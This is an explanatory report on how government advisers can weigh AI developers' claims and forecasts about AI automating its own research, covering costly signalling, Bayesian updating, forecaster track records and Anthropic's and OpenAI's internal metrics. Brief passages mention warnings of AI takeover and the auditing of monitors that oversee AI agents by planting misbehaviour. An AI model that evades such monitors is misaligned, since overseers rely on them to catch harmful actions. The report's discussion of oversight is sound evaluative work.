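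The result holds only if investors know that the company has the figure, can verify it, and know which way the company would like to mislead them, and if publishing it would not harm the company. These conditions rarely all hold for AI developers. Anthropic's reason for redacting some of METR's evidence, that it might help competitors, is plausible whatever the evidence showed. It can also be unclear which way a developer would like to mislead people. An investor would take a missing speed-up factor as a sign of slow progress, whereas a safety regulator might suspect that progress is alarmingly fast. A company that withholds the figure from everyone could be hiding either.

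A government can create conditions in which a company's refusal to answer is informative. It can ask for one specific figure that the company must already have, such as the share of its computing power that goes to AI systems doing research. It can also offer to have an assessor check the figure in confidence and report only whether it exceeds an agreed level. If trade secrets are safe and answering takes little effort, a company that still refuses has few innocent reasons for doing so, and an adviser can fairly assume that the answer would have been unwelcome to the company.

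### When actions count for more than words

People usually test a speaker's sincerity by looking at what the speaker will give up. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence used education to explain when this works. Suppose a degree adds $100,000 to a graduate's career earnings. It takes fees and effort worth $75,000 for an able student, but $150,000 for a weaker student, who has to work much harder. Only able students will take the degree, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful.

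A degree is a costly signal of ability because it would be too expensive for people who lack that ability. If it cost everyone the same $75,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a developer's sacrifice supports its claim only if a company that knew the claim was false would not have made the same sacrifice.

Anthropic's training delay is a recent test case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies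 are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay does little to postpone danger, even on assumptions friendly to the company's view of AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is not stopping its research, so most of the work that leads to such capabilities carries on. The estimate measures the safety benefit but not the cost to Anthropic, which might lose a lot of sales by releasing a product six weeks late even if its research barely slows. But a company that keeps almost all of its research progress has given up little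 of what it says matters most.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland thinks this would matter more if the company kept doing it, which would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently support the first. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is thus willing to wait longer if its rivals must too. A company would behave this way if it believed the danger and feared falling behind, but also if it simply wanted to slow its rivals.

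The financial cost of the delay is hard to see. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They closed up almost 16%, according to 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The delay may not have caused the rise. The shares had fallen below the offer price the week before and attracted bargain hunters, other AI stocks rose the same day, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Still, the share price can't be used as proof that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

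Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic would otherwise have done. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Both are guesses. Anthropic could settle the matter by letting an outside evaluator compare its earlier training schedule with how it used its computers in December.

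The delay is a weak signal by Spence's test, because a company that privately expected slow progress could have delayed too and enjoyed the same good publicity. The transfer of staff is a stronger signal. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If the company thought its safety problems were ordinary, it would gain little from reassigning some of its scarcest people. But the transfer mainly shows that Anthropic is worried about its next models, and it could be worried about theft or hacking without expecting AI to take over its research.

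The same test applies to Altman's statement in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing. A long delay would cost the company a lot of money, so it could be a much stronger signal than six weeks of training. But AI stocks were falling at the time, and a company may postpone a listing because it expects a poor price.

### Working out how far to move

An adviser can combine these judgements with simple arithmetic. The numbers below are invented to show the method. The example uses the previous section's claim that by 31 March 2028 OpenAI will have an AI system that can carry out three-month research projects on its own.

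Before hearing from the company, the adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. In odds, that is 20 to 80, or 0.25. The company then announces that it is on course. The adviser thinks there was a 90% chance it would say so if the claim were true and a 75% chance if it were false, because it wants to please investors either way. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.30, and dividing 0.30 by 1.30 converts the new odds to a probability of 23%, three percentage points higher than before the announcement.

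Next, an outside assessor with access to the company reports that its systems are completing longer projects than before. The adviser thinks such a report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.60 and the probability to 37.5%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on how much harm acting and waiting would each do.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
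|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Company's announcement | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Outside assessment | 2 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| Same assessment counted again by mistake | 2 | 1.20 | 55% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. A newspaper covers the assessment, a think tank cites the newspaper, and a briefing lists all three. If the adviser doubles the odds for a second document that only repeats the first, the estimate rises from 37.5% to 55%, and the adviser now judges the claim more likely true than false without any new evidence.

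Something close to this could have happened in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously given only a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Now all the project's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these and other changes of mind as responses to METR's report, and notes that many sceptics remained.

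The forecasters and Christiano made their revisions in large part because of METR's figure, so the three are not independent warnings, though they might look that way to a minister. If the adviser treated them as independent and gave each a ratio of 2, the estimate would rise from 23% to 71%. The forecasters and Christiano do add some evidence, because they are knowledgeable and could have dismissed the figure. If the adviser gives each of them a ratio of 1.1 on top of METR's 2, the result is 42%. METR also depended on Anthropic for access to the evidence, so its estimate is not entirely independent of what the company says about itself.

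To avoid this mistake, the adviser can trace each document back to the data behind it and group those that share a source. The likelihood ratio for each further document in a group should be how much more probable that document is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first document already exists. This ratio is close to 1 for a press summary, but could be almost as high as the first document's for a report by a second team that made its own measurements.

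The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Given the same announcement and the same assessment, an adviser who began at 5% would end at 11%, and one who began at 50% would end at 71%. Two advisers who agree about every document can therefore give a minister opposite advice. Each should write down their starting figure and the reasons for it. The most useful reason is usually how often similar predictions have come true.

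## Past predictions and outside forecasts

AI company leaders, academics and forecasting groups have all made predictions whose dates have now passed. An adviser should judge all of these predictions by the same standard, since it is easy to remember only the failures of forecasters one distrusts.

### How to score a forecaster

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who was always certain and always wrong would score 1.

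If a forecaster gives 90% to each of two events and only one happens, the errors are 0.1 and 0.9. Their squares are 0.01 and 0.81, which average to a score of 0.41. A forecaster who said 50% both times would score 0.25, which is better, because squaring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. It also penalizes exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

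Two predictions are very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Even someone who is right 90% of the time when 90% confident has an 18% chance of getting one of two such predictions right and the other wrong. Forecasters' scores can be compared only if they answered the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones.

Developers rarely give probabilities, so most of their predictions can't be given a Brier score. An adviser can still classify failed predictions by the type of mistake. Getting only the date wrong does less harm than getting the direction wrong, such as expecting growth where there is decline, because an adviser can correct for a forecaster who is regularly a year early by adding a year. Vague predictions are the hardest to deal with, since nobody can say afterwards whether they failed.

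### The developers' record

The best-known example is a prediction about computer code. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) records Amodei saying on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", which meant by September 2025 at the latest. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the window as six to nine months and judged the prediction largely true inside Anthropic. That error added three months to the deadline, which is a good reason to check the original wording.

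Amodei was discussing what would happen to programmers in general, so he probably meant code everywhere. If so, he was right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. In June 2026 even Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to use its own product, put the AI-written share of its new code at "more than 80%". If he meant only Anthropic's code, he was much closer. He also said that within twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code, but that prediction can't be scored because he said "may".

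A second prediction went to the US government in writing. In a submission to the White House dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) set out policies to prepare for powerful AI, which the company expected "in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic listed four properties that such systems would have:

- intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work can use;
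- the ability to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks;
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Four days later, Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience, with 70% or 80% confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would take another two, three or "maybe four" years. That range, March 2027 to March 2029, begins roughly where the White House's range ends. The government's summary included neither the later date nor a chance of failure. Because he gave a probability, his spoken forecast can be scored. If he meant 75% by March 2029, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

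Anthropic's written prediction had not yet expired in early December 2026. The company has a strong case on mathematics. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions, in September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Formal validation could take several years. The case is weaker on long tasks because people still had to step in during most of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. The prediction sets no standard of performance for robotics, so it is unclear whether a model that sends one command to a laboratory robot would count, or only one that can run the laboratory.

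*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to restate Anthropic's prediction so that events could prove it wrong. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that this one is unlikely to come true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had made intermediate predictions. A ministry could ask developers for these. If a developer put probabilities on ten checkable questions every year, the ministry would soon have a useful record of how accurate its predictions are.

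OpenAI's "research intern" is the only one of these goals that a company says it has met. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman saying in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. That wording was cautious enough that missing the goal would not strictly have contradicted him.

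OpenAI gives the definition it applied in the same post that announces success. The definition mentions tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but not how many of them the system must complete, how reliably, or with how much help. The success rates in the post come from an AI classifier that OpenAI ran on its own researchers' sessions, and the company left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The announcement may well be true in the everyday sense of "intern", since human interns need supervision too. An adviser could record that the prediction was right in direction and, according to the company, on time, but that there was no agreed test.

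These predictions are too few, and too famous, to give a reliable success rate. Todd looked at more of them and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher was 29 months away when the company set it, so the rule gives a range from March 2028 to January 2033. That is a long extrapolation, because Todd was scoring only 18 months of progress.

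Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That would be a good record for a forecast made in 2019, but a ministry deciding whether to build a testing laboratory now or in two years needs more precision.

### How outsiders have done

Outside forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, at least about what AI can do. An exception is a survey of 352 AI researchers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts for 32 milestones with events six years later and finds that they were about right overall.

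Almost everyone then underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in less than two years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast was on the right side of 50%, but anyone who gives 60% to a 15-year period cannot have thought success in the first year or so very likely. Todd, who sits on the panel and expects faster progress than most of its members, had given 7% for a solution by the end of 2027. If the September solution holds up, his Brier score on that question is 0.86.

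In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up would produce AGI. Their answers cannot be scored for accuracy because the question had no date and did not ask for a probability.

The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting world events. The panel was set up to produce precise forecasts, so its errors are easy to see. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the top AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A note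 below the article adds that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and luck could explain part of the jump.

Superforecasters even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of predicting future events, by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had probably matched them by July 2026. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, has objections to the benchmark.

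Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

People who expect fast progress did better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on a software test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025,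 but the companies were earning $30.4 billion.

Four of their forecasts were probabilities, but the one on AI's powers of persuasion has no score because OpenAI stopped rating that risk. The other three were the chances that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cyberattacks (60%), for biological and similar weapons (30%), and for models acting autonomously (65%). OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The outcomes also depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own models, so the score partly measures how well the forecasters predicted a company's decisions.

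Within this group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. So forecasting benchmarks accurately for one year is little evidence that someone is right about when human-level machines will arrive.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

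So it is reasonable to adjust outside forecasts of test scores upwards, but the same adjustment would have made many forecasts of AI's wider effects worse. Automated AI research falls between test scores and wider effects. Much of it is coding that a computer can check, and forecasters have been most wrong about that kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier expectation that AI could handle software tasks about four times longer when the results were easy to check, and now puts the figure at around 20 times. In ordinary work inside AI companies, however, AI manages shorter tasks than the standard tests suggest. Choosing what to study is even harder to check, because a bad choice may take months to show.

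### The newest forecasts

Few forecasters have predicted the automation of AI research directly, and those who have do not all mean the same thing by it. These are the most recent figures, with the panel's AGI forecasts for comparison:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
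| Its superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project's fastest forecaster | August 2026 | AI that could replace a company's human researchers | 50% before 2029 |
| All the AI Futures Project's forecasters | November 2026 | The same | Probably in 2027 |
| The same | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

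The two-decade gap exists partly because the forecasts are about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their peers. The system must do this on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could automate its own research long before it had a product that good at law and accountancy.

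The headline year, 2050, is the experts' median date for AGI if it arrives by 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and, from the experts' other answers, 20% by 2039. The experts were also forecasting opinion, since the question was whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report after misdescribing the answers to another question of this type.

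The panel disagrees with the companies, but its recent record makes it a weaker rebuttal than headlines such as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* suggest. While the experts were answering the spring survey, a new model nearly reached the length of software task they expected for the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project has published more of its own mistakes than most forecasters. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development. The group regarded 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though its members' median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group put it at 70% to 90%. It also recorded a clear miss on the scenario's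 prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that the 65% average came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to research productivity was only 17% of the predicted level. The project's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's autumn report on Anthropic is right, AI is now speeding up progress by an amount that the scenario reaches only five months later. Estimates of this speed-up have therefore gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year, so either AI's effect on research has changed very fast or nobody can measure it well yet.

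In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo also brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his model gave a chance of less than 4% to the speed-up that METR's report implied for November. Lifland and colleagues mainly doubted the model rather than METR's measurement, but had reached no firm conclusion about where the model went wrong. METR's own range for the overall pace was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so an adviser might reasonably doubt the measurement more than Lifland's group did.

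### Combining forecasts that share their data

Many outside forecasters rely on the developers' own figures. The AI Futures Project's August forecast shows how much this can matter. It used "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the group tracked uplift minus 1. It assumed this number would double at regular intervals until uplift reached about 20, when AI could work without the engineers.

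Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4 in April 2026 and a doubling time of about three and a half months, after an adjustment for one unusually strong model. Those figures give January 2027, so accepting the staff's estimates brings the date forward by 16 months. The surveys were not strictly comparable with each other, because the earlier result was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a different kind of average.

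The group also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The methods use different data, but the same few people chose the assumptions for each, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

By November the overlap was greater. One of the simple methods that Lifland and colleagues list extrapolates from staff's estimates of their own productivity, and another extrapolates from Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks it has automated. The full model uses METR's estimate, which relies on access that Anthropic granted. The people involved also overlap, as the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts, and Todd's assessment draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

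Before combining forecasts, an adviser has to check that they are for the same event under the same assumptions. The AI Futures Project, for example, bases its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. If a group gives a 60% chance of powerful AI by a certain date on that assumption, and the adviser sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to miss the date, the adjusted forecast is 75% of 60%, or 45%.

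The next step is to group forecasts by their main source of data, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad panel gives 10% and two teams that both rely on Anthropic's figures give 50% and 60%. A plain average of the three is 40%. Averaging the two teams first, to 55%, and then averaging that with the panel gives 32.5%. The groups can start with equal weights, but if the panel has underestimated the chance of similar events, the adviser should give it less weight and record how much less and why.

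An adviser who starts with the AI Futures Project's November forecast and then raises the estimate because of METR's report has counted that report twice, because the forecast already reflects it. Starting with forecasts made before the report and then adding the report separately avoids the double counting. A government could also ask forecasters in advance how much a particular test result would change their predictions. It would then have their answers before the result, and the excitement around it, arrived. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted a similar approach, asking eight specialists and ten superforecasters what they would predict under several hypothetical conditions.

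Based on forecasts made before METR's report, a starting estimate of about 20% to 50% seems defensible for the chance that OpenAI will have an AI system able to carry out three-month research projects by March 2028. In August, the AI Futures Project forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave even odds that AI would replace all human researchers, a more demanding event, by nine months after that date. Developers' tendency to predict advances too early and the requirement that the system work without help both lower the estimate. But an estimate close to zero is hard to justify, because outside forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress in coding and mathematics.

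## Reading the internal figures that developers publish

Internal figures are measurements that a developer takes of its own research, staff, models or computing and chooses to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI released many in 2026. The numbers are probably accurate, because many employees could expose a false one. But most measure how much the staff use AI or how much code the AI produces, while a minister wants to know how much sooner better AI will arrive. An adviser therefore needs to know exactly what the company counted and which other number would show whether the figure means what it seems to.

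### Anthropic's figures on code

Anthropic's June report says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Because the figure counts only accepted code, it is good evidence that staff rely on Claude for most of their programming. But it counts every line equally, so a thousand lines of routine tests outweigh the ten lines that make a new training method work. To estimate how much labour Claude saves, an adviser would need to know how many hours staff spend instructing it and checking its code, and how much of that code they later replace.

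Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The report's introduction instead compares current output with 2021 to 2025. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two baselines would give different multiples, and a briefing should state which one it uses. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding, but an AI can still write long-winded code. Many of the staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all agreed. A count of merged changes still in use after six months, and of the faults found in them, would be more informative than these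 opinions.

An adviser can also check the two figures against each other. Suppose an engineer now merges 800 lines of code for every 100 in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of them, people write the other 160, which is 60% more than they wrote before they had coding agents. That is hard to believe, especially as the report quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. Claude's share may be well above 80%; at 90%, people would be writing 80 lines. Anthropic may also count some code that Claude helped to write as human, or the typical engineer may differ from the company as a whole. Anthropic could easily clarify this.

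### Anthropic's figures on research

Several of Anthropic's other measurements come closer to research. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task stays the same from one model to the next, so the improvement must come from the models. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for Anthropic's largest training runs and left much less to gain, so it doesn't follow that Claude could make those runs 52 times faster. Anthropic could publish how much Claude has sped them up.

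In another experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. AI research methods often succeed in small tests and then fail at scale, so it would be useful to know what share of AI-discovered improvements still work in full-sized models.

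Anthropic has tried to measure judgement too. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whose idea was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, a model with worse judgement than theirs could still beat their choices often. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful than either number, although a grader from the same family of models may favour suggestions that resemble its own. Repeating the exercise with randomly chosen moments and human graders would deal with both problems.

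Anthropic also uses a Claude model to grade its staff's everyday Claude Code sessions. It reports that the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. However, the tasks can change from month to month, and users will not correct mistakes they fail to notice. Anthropic could have experts regrade a random sample of sessions and publish how often they disagreed with the model's grades.

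Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

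A rise that large in five months is hard to dismiss, but it could have happened in very different ways. Suppose that in March people closely supervised 99 tasks and left one to Claude. If in August they still supervised 99 and Claude did 35, its share would be 26%, but it would have replaced no human work, and the 34 extra tasks might be ones that nobody would otherwise have done. If Claude had instead taken over 26% of the original workload and required no human time for it, the same researchers could get through about a third more work. An adviser should ask what the percentage is a share of, whether the number of closely supervised tasks has fallen, and what "high-level" means, since approving a plan every hour is a different job from reading a report at the end of the week.

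The oversight measure covers whether people can follow what agents do on Anthropic's systems and step in. It is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing, but a company that hands research to agents faster than it can check their results has a safety problem whatever the pace of progress. A high rate of monitoring would not be reassuring if the monitors missed serious misbehaviour. To test them, the company could plant examples of misbehaviour among the agents' actions and publish how many the monitors caught.

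Governments can infer a company's priorities from its figures on computing power, provided the figures cover all of it. According to OpenAI's September report, the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, and within a week the computing power going to that class of models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. Staff switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so someone who saw only the 59.2% figure would wrongly conclude that research had slowed sharply. For judging self-improvement, the most useful breakdown would separate the computing power that runs AI systems working as researchers from the computing power that runs their experiments. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

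### OpenAI's figures on agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of an AI agent's running time, for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked, so their use grew quickly over the summer. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this does not mean research is three times faster, because the figure measures running time, not what the agents achieve. An agent that repeats a mistake for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that solves a hard problem in that time. OpenAI could report what share of the running time led to code that staff accepted or experiments whose results they used.

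Spending on agents is somewhat better evidence of their value. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day. At $600 a day, a researcher would use $150,000 of AI over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI is short of chips and could sell that capacity, so it presumably thinks the agents are worth a good deal. But these amounts overstate what the company gives up, because it doesn't pay retail prices. OpenAI's follow-up report of 18 November compares agent use with the cost of human labour, which is a more natural comparison than hours.

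Falling demand for human technical help at OpenAI may be as informative as more conspicuous changes. Several teams used to hold regular sessions where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Fewer people also posted in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Nobody designed the sessions to measure AI's usefulness, so there was little reason to manipulate attendance. These declines suggest that agents have removed one source of delay, though the report does not give a figure for the time saved.

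The November report also gives success rates. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

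These differences make the rise since March hard to interpret, because researchers also changed what they asked agents to do. OpenAI's September report mentions notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, and agents are good at monitoring. If researchers delegated only the two kinds of task that EconoTimes mentions, and agents never improved at either, the overall success rate would be 30.4% when monitoring made up 10% of the tasks and 46.6% when it made up 40%. A change in what people delegate could therefore raise the success rate by about 16 percentage points by itself.

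The figures may also understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI says that staff increasingly delegate higher-level work, so the tasks within each time band may have become harder. The company could settle this by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers set in March. Until it does, the fairest reading is that agents have improved by an uncertain amount at tasks lasting a few hours, and that they still fail or need help with more than half of them.

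The September report also classifies the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to study to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities, but the report measures output in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a decision to abandon a project takes very few of them. An adviser who wants to know whether AI has begun to steer the research should ask how often researchers adopt its proposals about what to do next.

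### Pretraining loss

The measures so far concern what goes into research. Pretraining loss measures something that comes out of it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, and the loss shows how badly it does this on text that it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. As a formula,

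loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.84. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The same quantity also goes by the names log-perplexity and cross-entropy.

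On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss since 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques for improving AI mostly harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. He admits that publishing the record helps competitors, so OpenAI gives up more by releasing it than it would by releasing a count of lines of code.

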